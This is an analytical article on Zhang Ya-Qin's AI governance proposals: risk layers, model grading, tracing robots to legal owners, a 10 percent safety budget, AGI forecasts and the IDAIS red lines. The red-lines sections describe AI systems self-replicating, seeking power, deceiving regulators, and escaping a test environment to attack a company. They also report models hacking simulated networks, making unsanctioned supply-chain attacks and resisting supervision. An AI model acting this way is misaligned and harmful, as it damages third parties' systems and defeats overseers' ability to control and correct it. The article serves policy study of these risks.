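# Zhang Ya-Qin's proposals for AI red lines and a minimum share of spending on AI safety

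## What did Zhang Ya-Qin propose, and what risks did he have in mind?

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, born 1966) is a computer scientist and former technology executive who holds a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2024 he proposed several measures for governing artificial intelligence. They included red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show whatever the benefit, and a rule that at least 10 percent of AI spending go to research on the risks. The measures mostly concern large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for the big general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Zhang thinks these models will lead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most definitions of AGI describe a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Zhang's definition also includes physical and biological tasks, and in 2024 he expected AGI in this broader sense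 within 15 to 20 years.

Zhang trained as an electrical engineer and did his early research on digital video. He joined Microsoft at the end of the 1990s, ran its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, and rose to corporate vice president and chairman of Microsoft China. He left to serve as president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, from 2014 to 2019. His post at Tsinghua University (清华大学) dates from 2020, according to its staff page *张亚勤*, and that year he founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The staff page still lists him as dean, but Yang Liu has held that position since 2025, according to Tsinghua AIR's *About Dean*. Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team* now lists Zhang as founding dean and chair professor. The handover probably came in the second half of 2025, since Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang* (2025) still listed him as dean on 6 June of that year.

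Zhang has done much of his public work on AI risk through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. He convened the first one, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao and with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Nineteen people signed the resulting Oxford statement, which called for red lines and for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. It appeared on 31 October in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. In the announcement, Zhang himself said that governments and companies should "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering", without naming a figure.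 The group has met four times since, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

### The talk at the China Development Forum

Zhang set out his own programme on 24 March 2024, five months after the Oxford statement, in a talk at the China Development Forum, an annual conference at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse in Beijing. The Development Research Center of the State Council, a policy institute under China's cabinet, hosts the Forum, and the China Development Research Foundation (中国发展研究基金会) organises it. In *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（小组讨论二）* (2024), the foundation describes the Forum as a platform that serves central decision-making and China's economic exchanges with other countries.

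The Forum's listeners are officials and heads of large firms, many of them foreign, who could act on a proposal but are not obliged to. According to the Foundation's summaries of the same afternoon, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote (*人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（主题发言一）* (2024)), and another panel included the heads of the German car-parts maker ZF, the consultancy McKinsey and the ratings company S&P Global (*人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（小组讨论一）* (2024)). Zhang's own panel included the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC and the mining executive Andrew Forrest, who went further than Zhang and warned of a superintelligent species overtaking human beings if nobody regulated it.

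In February, Zhang told the China Entrepreneurs Forum that the dangers of AI included the misuse of models by "bad people" and the imitation of a person's biological data, according to China Daily's *CEF guests share ideas on building China's new development pattern* (2024). He argued that the research was still young enough to change direction, as long as people were aware of the risks. By March he had grouped those risks into layers.

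### Three layers of risk

Zhang started from a forecast that companies and governments would use large models on a large scale across many fields over the next five years. The Chinese financial news service Yicai reported him as saying that the risk was still manageable but would climb quickly once AI moved out of software.

The first layer is the digital world, where models already produce errors and falsehoods. The harm is mostly that people come to believe false things. Zhang illustrates how fast this layer has grown with an example from his time running Microsoft Research Asia, when a team spent three months collecting recordings of him to build a digital double with his face and voice. The same job now takes seconds, and people cannot easily tell the copy from the real person.

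The second layer involves the same faults in models that control physical devices. Large models hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently and with no sign of doubt. A pharmacist may catch a dose of medicine that a chatbot has invented, but if the same model controls a machine that gives injections, there may be no text for anyone to check. According to Yicai's report, Zhang expected this kind of problem in robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect a computer directly to the brain). He argued that a constant rate of error does more damage as the things models control become more physical and more numerous. He didn't claim that the models would get worse.

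The third layer concerns AI's connections to the economy, the financial system, the military and, in the Foundation's summary, the power grid. Neither account of the talk reports him explaining how a failure would unfold. A likely reason for concern is that millions of people depend on a grid or a payment network without having chosen to use AI, and one bad decision inside it would hurt them all.

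Zhang's argument in March 2024 was fairly thin. He listed categories of risk but gave no probabilities and hardly any cases. He was more specific in November 2026, in an interview with the *China Economic Times* that NetEase (网易) carried as *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026). He said AI agents can split a goal into several thousand steps and carry them out unattended, and that every step is a risk. He also said developers had found before release that some frontier models could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities, and had to delay the launch and add safeguards. Another concern was AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors, while people do less and less.

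By then, Zhang had changed the layers. The second now included finance and military command alongside machines and living bodies, and the third was an accident that threatens human survival, which he considered as dangerous as nuclear weapons and lethal viruses. He already held this view in 2023, when he signed a one-sentence declaration that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also signed the Oxford statement, which speaks of a possible existential risk "in the coming decades". Either he left existential risk out of his list for an audience of ministers and chief executives, or the people who summarised the talk omitted it.

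Zhang also does not think that alignment, the effort to make AI understand and follow human values, will permanently remove the danger. He sees a paradox in alignment, because a machine that can properly grasp human values may already be intelligent enough to develop its own. Even strict alignment at the outset could wear off as the system improves itself. He therefore wants the research to continue for as long as AI keeps developing, which helps explain why he wants a standing budget for it.

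### The five recommendations of June 2024

Zhang put his proposals in writing on 6 June 2024, in a short paper titled *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"). Most of it is about where large models and self-driving cars are heading. His five recommendations on governance are in the fourth part.

Zhang first proposes sorting large models into classes and fitting the rules to each class, so that a harmless application does not carry the same burden as a dangerous one. He would set conditions for each setting in which models are used, with strict safety standards in high-risk settings such as medicine and driving. He would also have assessors measure a model's accuracy, reliability, safety and protection of privacy, as well as qualities such as response speed and resource use. In the 2026 interview he added that, as a rule of thumb, ordinary applications need no heavy regulation,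 while models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) should face constant assessment and restrictions on where anyone may use them. He often compares this with medicines, which go through three phases of clinical trials before they reach the market.

A model's use and size can suggest different levels of risk, though. A small model inside a surgical robot is dangerous because of what it is used for, while a huge one that drafts marketing copy is dangerous, if at all, because of what else it could do. Zhang seems to want both to count, which is sensible, but he does not say which should take priority when they conflict. He offers a principle for a grading system but leaves open the hard part of building one, including how many grades there should be, who would assign them and what score would keep a model off the market.

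His second recommendation deals with identity and responsibility. People should label AI output, including "digital humans" such as artificial presenters, much as publishers label advertisements, so that users know what they are looking at. Every robot must also map to a legal entity, either a person or an organisation such as a company. Zhang calls the robot a subordinate (从属体) and the entity behind it the principal (主体). If the robot does something wrong, the act can be traced to the principal.

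If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian and breaks her arm, under Zhang's scheme the robot's identity could be traced to the company that operates it, and the company would have to answer for the injury. The company could not argue that the robot's software made the choice by itself, because the robot has no legal standing apart from the company. Zhang said in the NetEase interview that an AI system cannot itself be a responsible party, and that a software agent is only the "subordinate or mirror" of somebody who can. The scheme also includes grading, so if regulators had classed pavement delivery as a high-risk use, the robot would have had to meet a safety standard before it was deployed.

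The scheme would help the injured woman considerably by giving her the name of a responsible party. It would not settle how the operator, the manufacturer and a third firm that trained the model should split the damages, or whether she must prove that any of them was careless. Zhang's paper does not address these questions. The rule also assumes that the harm is small enough for somebody to pay for. A firm can compensate a pedestrian, but no firm could cover the losses from the collapse of a financial system, so tracing responsibility helps much more with Zhang's second layer of risk than with his third.

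The remaining recommendations are a minimum share of spending on AI safety, red lines, and international coordination. Companies, national foundations and research institutions would spend at least 10 percent of what they invest in large models on AI risk research. International coordination would include joint laboratories, common technical standards and a mechanism for working together on security and data privacy.

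Almost all of this was already in the March talk.

| Subject | Forum talk, March 2024 | June 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A recommendation of its own | Part of the recommendation on identity |
| Responsibility | Map each robot to a person or firm, and register it | Map each robot to a person or firm |
| Grading | Graded regulation of models by field, such as the physical world and biological systems | Classes of model, limits by use, and evaluation |
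| Research on risk | More investment; 10 percent in Yicai's report | 10 percent or more of investment in large models |
| Red lines | A reference to the IDAIS statement agreed in Beijing that month | Two of them written out |
| International coordination | A remark attached to the red lines | A recommendation of its own |

The most important change may be the absence of the word "registration" (注册) in June. In March, Zhang had asked for a mechanism to keep a list connecting identity numbers to owners, without which the numbers are of little use. In June he kept the mapping but did not mention the list. His proposal for grading also seems slightly softer, with the regulatory system of March replaced by classes, limits and evaluations. Neither difference is strong evidence that his position changed, because the March wording comes from the organisers' summary and may not be his own. By November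 2026 the newspaper was listing three remedies: graded evaluation, the mapping of agents to real entities, and the 10 percent. The interviewers brought up the red lines separately, as an achievement of the Beijing meeting.

### Advice from an industry scientist

In the paper, Zhang calls these proposals recommendations (建议) and attaches no draft law, penalty or deadline. But parts of the programme could hardly work without law. A company has little reason to accept responsibility for a robot that has hurt someone unless a court or regulator can force it to.

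He also does not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Yicai quotes him as wanting scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs to "simultaneously develop and govern", and he opens the June 2024 paper by calling AI the engine of a fourth industrial revolution. The panel he joined at the Boao Forum three days after the Beijing talk took a similar line, combining optimism about AI with calls for more oversight, according to Xinhua's *Experts at Boao forum express optimism about AI but urge oversight* (2024). In 2023 he had declined to sign the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. He told the *China Economic Times* that if one company stops, others will take the opportunity to speed up. That is a serious objection to a pause by a single firm, but a weaker one to a pause that everybody observes. It also counts to some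 degree against his own proposal for a minimum share of spending on safety, since a firm that moves a tenth of its budget to safety while its rivals do not will lose some ground too.

Zhang has a stake in how AI is regulated. Since 2018 he has chaired the industry alliance around Apollo, the self-driving platform that Baidu started, and his World Economic Forum profile, *Ya-Qin Zhang*, credits him with a dozen successful technology ventures. His institute, Tsinghua AIR, exists to bring AI into industry, and in a recruitment brochure it put the share of its core team with experience of industrial research and development at 78 percent. A reader could reasonably suspect him of preferring rules that let development continue, and his do. But they also apply to his own line of business, since Zhang gave medicine and self-driving cars in the June 2024 paper as examples of high-risk uses that call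 for strict safety standards.

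## When does he expect AGI?

Zhang's forecast of 15 to 20 years puts AGI between 2039 and 2044. In the June 2024 paper, he divided progress towards AGI into three domains, in each of which AI must pass what he calls the "new Turing test". He allowed up to five years, until 2029, for digital intelligence, which covers understanding and producing language, images, sound and video. He allowed up to ten years, until 2034, for physical intelligence, meaning robots, driverless cars and other machines that understand their surroundings and act in them. He allowed up to twenty years, until 2044, for biological intelligence, which joins large models to living bodies and includes brain-computer interfaces, drug development and the life sciences.

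Zhang bases his date for AGI on the domain he expects to take longest. He would not call a system in 2035 AGI, even if it could write, program and drive better than almost anyone, because it would not have passed the biological test.

### The new Turing test

In the original test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Zhang says in an undated text from Tsinghua AIR (清华大学智能产业研究院) that ChatGPT has already passed this test, which is presumably why he wanted a new one.

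The June 2024 paper gives something like a pass mark for only one task, driving. A driverless car must be at least ten times safer than a human driver, drive naturally, and suit its passengers' habits. Zhang sums this up as "good driver" (好司机) plus "old driver" (老司机), Chinese slang for someone experienced.

Zhang was more general in March 2025, when he told the *Global Times* that AGI means surpassing the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks. By "great majority" he meant more than 95 percent. Someone could at least start to test this by listing tasks and counting those on which an AI system meets the standard. But the definition is vaguest in biology, the domain that decides Zhang's date, because in parts of biology there is no human performance to compare against. An AI system can be compared with human chemists at designing a drug, but no person does the job of a brain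 implant.

In June 2026, Zhang told the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves that AI does not have to imitate people or surpass them. That is hard to reconcile with a definition of AGI based on surpassing them. He may have been talking about what makes AI useful, not what makes it AGI. For example, a robot that unloads lorries can be worth buying even if a person does it better.

### Why software comes first

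Zhang explains the order mainly in terms of data. In the June 2026 interview, he said the internet has accumulated more than 20 years of text, pictures and video, all of which developers can use to train models. With enough data and computing power, the models become more capable in general. He added in October, in a *China Economic Times* interview carried by NetEase (网易), that programming, video and mathematics have advanced fastest because their data are structured and the results are easy to verify. A model that writes a faulty program can run it, detect the error and try again within seconds, entirely on a computer.

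A robot learning to pour tea has none of these advantages. There are few robots to collect data, they work in very different places, and their owners store the data in incompatible formats and do not share it. Each attempt also takes as long as pouring real tea, and someone has to clean up when it fails. Zhang calls this the "atom bottleneck", because feedback from the physical world comes only as fast as physical events happen. Physical processes do not follow Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips getting denser and cheaper, and he does not think more computing power will solve the problem of controlling joints and hands.

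Researchers can get around the shortage by recording people's actions from a first-person view, letting robots gather their own data, or simulating the world and training robots inside the simulation. Skills learned in simulation often fail outside it, so Zhang's institute is working on a loop that goes from the real world into simulation and back. He expects results soon in particular settings, but he calls the loop very difficult.

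This is also why he separates factory robots from household ones. A factory changes little from day to day, and a robot there can run on wheels, which he estimates cuts the cost by about a third compared with legs. A home is cluttered and unpredictable, and a robot there has to talk to people and work out what they want. Zhang said in June 2026 that general household robots might be more than ten years away and that some scientific problems remain unsolved.

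He says much less about why biology should take twenty years. Ge (2026), in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*, reported him as saying that biological AI needs a still longer development cycle, and that researchers are building models of cells and proteins, aiming for one general model for the life sciences. The atom bottleneck is presumably worse here, since cells grow at their own pace and trials on patients take years. That helps explain why biology comes last, but it gives less support for the specific figure of twenty years.

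### How the dates have moved

Zhang has repeated the forecast at least twice since the June 2024 paper. He gave the *Global Times* roughly the same intervals in March 2025. He gave them again on 30 September 2025 in a public conversation with Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025). Converted into years, they look like this:

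| Date of forecast | Digital | Physical | Biological, and so AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | by 2029 | by 2034 | 2039 to 2044 |
| March 2025 | about 2030 | about 2035 | 2040 to 2045 |
| September 2025 | about 2029 | about 2035 | 2040 to 2045 |

Zhang gave several interviews in 2026, but he does not seem to have published an AGI date that year. The undated institute text gives a looser estimate of "ten or even twenty years". It mentions a meeting on 10 March "this year", which took place in 2024, so the text is from the same year as the paper but could have been written before or after it. The estimate would allow AGI as early as 2034. Zhang may have changed his mind about the early end of the range, or he may have been speaking loosely.

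His digital estimate fell from five years to four. The other two stayed at 10 years and 15 to 20 years, so those predicted dates moved about a year later, which means little with numbers this round. His forecast for robots has slipped further. In the 2024 institute text, robots were to outnumber people within ten years. He again said ten years in March 2025, and about ten in October 2026.

The physical stage may be slipping too. Ge reported in June 2026 that Zhang expected a "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI, a breakthrough as visible as the chatbot's release in late 2022, in around five years, or about 2031. He expects digital AI to pass the new test in about 2029, more than six years after ChatGPT's release. If physical AI took as long after its own breakthrough, it would pass in about 2037 or 2038. That would still be early enough that his AGI date would not have to change.

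Some people in the robot business are more hopeful. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, put the same moment two to three years away at the earliest, according to 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (2026). Wang gave an earliest date rather than a best guess, so the two-year difference from Zhang's forecast may not be a real disagreement. Wang was also speaking the day after his company's shares had closed 460 percent above their offer price.

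### Cars and architectures

The June 2024 paper also contains shorter-term forecasts, which give some idea of how well Zhang judges the pace of progress. He predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for driverless cars in 2025, meaning that they would drive as well as an experienced person in one large city with complicated traffic. By his own account, this has more or less happened. He said in June 2026 that engineers had largely overcome the technical difficulties, and in October that the leading companies' cars were already safer than human drivers.

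Zhang named no city and gave no accident figures, and his word alone is not enough evidence because he has a stake in the industry. "Safer than human drivers" is also a much lower standard than the tenfold margin in his new Turing test. In late 2025, Zhang wrote in a signed editorial for the journal *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报) that driverless cars would have their "DeepSeek moment", named after the Chinese language model, by 2030. He described this as a major breakthrough in perception, decision-making and control. It is odd that driverless cars would still need such a breakthrough if they had their ChatGPT moment that same year. The 2025 forecast looks right if it only required good driving in one city, but unproven if it required passing the full test.

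His second forecast was that 10 percent of new cars would have level 4 automation by 2030, meaning they can drive without human supervision within set conditions. The 2025 editorial repeats it as "more than 10 percent". The forecast isn't due yet, but it is ambitious. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of new cars a year, so a tenth of them would be millions of vehicles, far more than taxi fleets are likely to buy. Ordinary buyers would have to want the feature, and regulators would have to allow it. Zhang says the remaining challenges are large-scale commercial operation, policy and regulation. Those can take longer than the engineering.

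He also predicted that new designs could displace today's main AI architectures within five years, by mid-2029. The most important current architecture is the Transformer, which nearly all large language models use. Zhang argued that large models are wasteful. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and uses only a small part of itself to answer a question, while a large model, as he described it, may use all its resources for any question. He wanted a hundredfold gain in efficiency and thought it would require new algorithms.

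Half of the five years have passed, and the Transformer is still in place. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, treats it as the structural foundation of AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Zhang also weakens his own case in his editorial, where he says the unit cost of running a model falls by 90% every year. Cost is not the same as energy, and he adds that the computing power AI agents need grows tenfold a year, which would cancel the saving. Still, developers have less reason to abandon a design that keeps getting cheaper. This forecast looks the weakest of the three, though a replacement could still arrive by 2029.

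### Hassabis and Legg

Other prominent forecasters expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, according to The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). Digg reported in November 2026 that his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

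Zhang's date for AGI is ten to fifteen years later than Hassabis's, but the two men define AGI differently. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which requires no robot hands or brain implants. The closest match in Zhang's scheme is the digital stage, which he expects by about 2029, nearly the same date as Hassabis's. Legg's "minimal" version requires only the cognitive abilities of a typical person, so it sets a lower bar than Zhang's 95 percent and doesn't require a body.

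Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, but not all of it. Zhang's digital stage is about handling language, images, sound and video. By the same date, Hassabis expects a stronger system, one he could work with to figure out the next level of physics. In June 2026 he said the change would be ten times as big as the industrial revolution and ten times as fast, taking a decade instead of a century. If he is right, such systems would speed up work on robots and medicine, and Zhang's estimate of 2044 would be far too late.

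Whether they could do so depends on what is slowing that work down. More intelligence helps a great deal if researchers lack good ideas, but much less if they are mostly waiting for experiments to finish. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is some evidence for Zhang's view. DeepMind spun it off in 2021 to turn its AI work in biology into medicines. When it raised 2.1 billion dollars in May 2026, it was still only planning to apply for its first human trial by the end of that year. This is only one company, and its tools have improved a lot since it began, but five years from founding to a first application is the sort of pace Zhang has in mind.

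### Why he does not want to wait

Although his forecast for AGI is 2044, Zhang wants technical research on the risks to start now, with officials involved from the beginning. In the institute text, he says some technologists want to finish the technology first and let governments regulate it afterwards. He disagrees, arguing that it may be too late by then.

Most of the dangers he lists do not require AGI. In June 2026 he repeated his earlier warnings about power grids and financial networks and added nuclear plants. A system far short of AGI could do serious damage if someone gave it control of any of these. In his 2025 editorial, he wrote that the risk of people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium", and that models deceiving people and resisting human supervision had become a more prominent problem.

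Zhang told the *Global Times* that the technical risks can be overcome. This fits his urgency if overcoming them takes years of research. His timetable also leaves less time than his AGI date suggests, because software agents that deceive people or escape control belong to the digital stage, which he expects AI to complete by about 2029.

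## What would the red lines forbid, and who has taken them up?

The red lines mostly concern things an AI system could do from inside a computer, such as copying itself or breaking into a network, so they could matter long before AI reaches AGI as Zhang defines it. The signatories of the Oxford statement of October 2023 described what should happen when a system crosses a red line, but did not list any lines. They wanted "immediate termination" of the system and all its copies, and wanted governments to cooperate in preserving the ability to do this, according to the text that CHAI published. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines.

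The Chinese version is stricter on that last point. Developers "must" (必须) demonstrate this to obtain regulators' approval, which sounds like a licence, while in the English version they "should" demonstrate it to regulators. Stuart Russell took the strict view in the same announcement: "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems."

Shutting down every copy of a model is feasible while it runs only in its developer's data centres, but close to impossible once the developer has let anyone download it, because nobody knows where all the copies are. The signatories wanted mandatory registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives, but someone who means to keep a dangerous copy running is unlikely to register it.

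### The five Beijing lines

The group wrote its first list of red lines in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as the Beijing statement. Zhang and the other signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and expected to add to it.

| Red line | What it forbids | Ability or act | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copying or improving itself, or creating systems at least as able, without human approval and help | Ability | "explicit human approval" |
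| Power seeking | Taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Act | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Making people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Act | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability | "serious", "equivalent" |
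| Deception | Consistently misleading designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Ability | "consistently" |

The deception line is narrower than its name suggests, so a chatbot that lies about the weather does not cross it. The line protects the other four red lines, because a test for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model can hide them.

Zhang's June 2024 paper contains only the first two red lines, translated almost word for word and followed by an ellipsis that presumably stands for the other three. He also borrowed the opening of the Beijing statement, in which the signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks", but left out the existential ones.

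### The enforcement plan

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Each country's regulators would then adopt common requirements to prevent systems from crossing the red lines. An international audit would check whether a country's rules met the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Companies in a country with lax rules would lose customers abroad, which would give their government a reason to tighten those rules.

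Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

The market penalty would probably work best on small countries. The United States and China have large home markets, and each would have to be willing to shut out the other's companies. The audit also covers a country's regulations, so a government could pass by having good rules that it hardly enforces. Zhang's paper contains none of this plan, though his recommendations on evaluation and common standards are broadly consistent with it.

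### What the wording leaves open

The red lines differ in whether they forbid an ability or an act. A model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack crosses the fourth line even if it never does so, and testers can discover this before anyone gets hurt. But this line also forbids an ability that defenders could use to find weaknesses in their own networks. The power-seeking line avoids this problem because it forbids only acts, but unless testers catch a violation in a simulation, they may discover it too late.

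The word "unduly" is the hardest to interpret. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, asks whether a system counts as seeking power when it gives a persuasive answer or acquires more computing power for a harmless task. The essay suggests forbidding any action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That is easier to test, but it would also forbid an assistant from renting extra servers at its user's request. The essay also suggests listing special cases as an alternative, which seems more promising.

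The word "substantially" in the weapons line has a different problem. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Russell and eight co-authors point out that whether advice on weapons is effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An answer that is useless to an expert may be a real help to a student. Their cyber line is simpler than Beijing's because it forbids breaking into computer systems without authorisation, whether or not this causes damage.

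The OECD site's essay treats self-replication as one of the easier lines to define, because copying involves identifiable actions. Self-improvement, the other half of the line, is harder to define. Suppose a developer asks its current model to help build the next one, and an engineer approves the project on Friday. Over the weekend the model chooses training data, writes code and runs several thousand small experiments. On Monday the engineer reads a summary and approves the main training run.

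The result is a new, more capable system, which the Beijing statement expressly covers. It is unclear whether this crosses the line. The developer gave general approval on Friday, but that may not have been "explicit" enough to cover each experiment. The statement also requires human "assistance", and an engineer who only reads a summary provides very little.

The harder issue is that the line forbids being *able* to do this without approval. A model that can do nearly all the work with permission probably has the skill to do it without permission. If the line applies to skill alone, developers must not build models this good at AI research. If it applies to the whole system, including its access controls, they can comply by ensuring the model cannot start a training run without an engineer's key. The second reading seems more natural and would let useful work continue, but it makes the line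 only as secure as the controls.

In his paper, Zhang expects large models to develop in several directions, including agents that write their own code and reach a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation" (自我迭代、升级和优化). A few pages later, he forbids AI to improve itself without human approval. The two passages are compatible if a person actually controls the upgrades.

### Objections and replies

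Even with exact wording, developers may be unable to prove that they comply. The essay on the OECD's site concedes that for many current language models "probably they cannot", because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and people keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The essay argues that safety requirements should still depend on what humanity needs, whether or not developers know how to meet them. A nuclear operator, for example, has to show an extremely low chance of failure before starting a reactor, even if that means redesigning the reactor.

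The reply is reasonable, but if nobody can supply the proof, a regulator who insists on it must block every frontier model. That amounts to the pause that Zhang declined to support in 2023. The Beijing signatories avoided this problem by accepting either rigorous testing or mathematical proof. Developers can do the testing now, although a model that behaves well in every test may still cross a red line later.

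Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and another signatory of the Beijing statement, raised a difficulty with enforcement in a September 2026 interview with Yicai. Nuclear tests leave traces that satellites and seismographs can detect, and a small number of state institutions carry out most of them, whereas AI models are software built by many competing companies. He still wants international supervision, because he doesn't expect individual countries or companies to restrain themselves.

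The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, answer doubts about enforcement by pointing to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which rival powers negotiated during the Cold War. The biological precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining that treaty. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, which is a better answer to at least part of the problem. Training a frontier model requires such a site, and these are hard to hide, though copying a finished model is much harder to detect.

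Some governments may refuse to accept red lines. Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Global Call's organisers note that smaller countries produced a binding ban on landmines without the largest military powers. But a red-lines treaty without the United States would not cover many of the AI systems it was meant for.

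Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, makes a different criticism. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he describes risk prevention as "passive" and wants to move towards an "active" symbiosis between people and AI. He worries about systems that evolve to exploit human limitations. A fixed list of prohibitions might not cover what such a system would do, though the Beijing signatories did plan to extend theirs.

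### Have AI systems crossed the lines?

Zhang Hongjiang thinks AI systems have probably crossed some of the red lines already. He told Yicai this after an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He was worried less by the amount of damage than by the fact that nobody had designed the model to do harm.

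In the incident, a system attacked a real company without being told to. Whether the attack crossed the Beijing cyber line depends on whether the system could also have caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Zhang Hongjiang did not discuss the line's wording.

Stronger evidence of ability came on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models against simulated company networks. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help, and found routes that the designers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50.

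The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But an intruder who controls a company's network can usually do serious financial damage, so the underlying models are probably over the line or very close to it. The public versions, with safeguards on, may not be. As in the example of the successor model, the answer depends on whether the "system" includes its safeguards.

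OpenAI has a similar line. It rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026 it gave Astra that rating, the first model to receive it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release. Under the Oxford statement, a model that crossed a red line would have to be shut down, along with every copy.

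In September the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is more evidence of the model's inclinations than of its skill, and the Beijing cyber line does not cover inclinations.

The evidence on weapons is less direct. The Beijing line forbids systems from substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In the IDAIS statement from London in April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, the signatories wrote that controlled studies had found "substantial" help from AI with virology protocols, compared with internet access alone. Virology protocols are not weapons, so this finding does not establish that systems have crossed the line, but it makes it harder to argue that they are still far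 from doing so.

### How the scientists' demands changed

At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists kept the Beijing lines and said more about the institutions needed to enforce them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that developers show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those set in Beijing. An international body could later set standards for verification and make market access depend on compliance. Futurism found the statement "relatively vague" about what the risks were. That seems a little unfair, since the statement refers to the Beijing list, which is fairly specific.

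The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for red lines that outsiders could verify. It also warned that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety measures. That comes close to saying that systems had crossed the deception line, although a system can undermine a safety measure without consistently misleading the people who test for the other lines.

Zhang also signed the London statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The statement does not use the phrase "red line". Instead, its signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted this backed by a "legal compact" and not just voluntary promises. The delay need not be permanent, because its purpose is to give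 people time to assess the risks and repair vulnerable systems.

Under the Beijing statement, no system should have the forbidden abilities. In London, the scientists assumed that such abilities were coming and focused on who could use them and when. This is a retreat from prohibition, at least for cyberattacks, but probably a realistic one, since they expected people with very limited resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead.

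### Influence and similar language

In January 2024, two months before the Beijing statement, Chinese Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI development needed a red line that nobody should cross.

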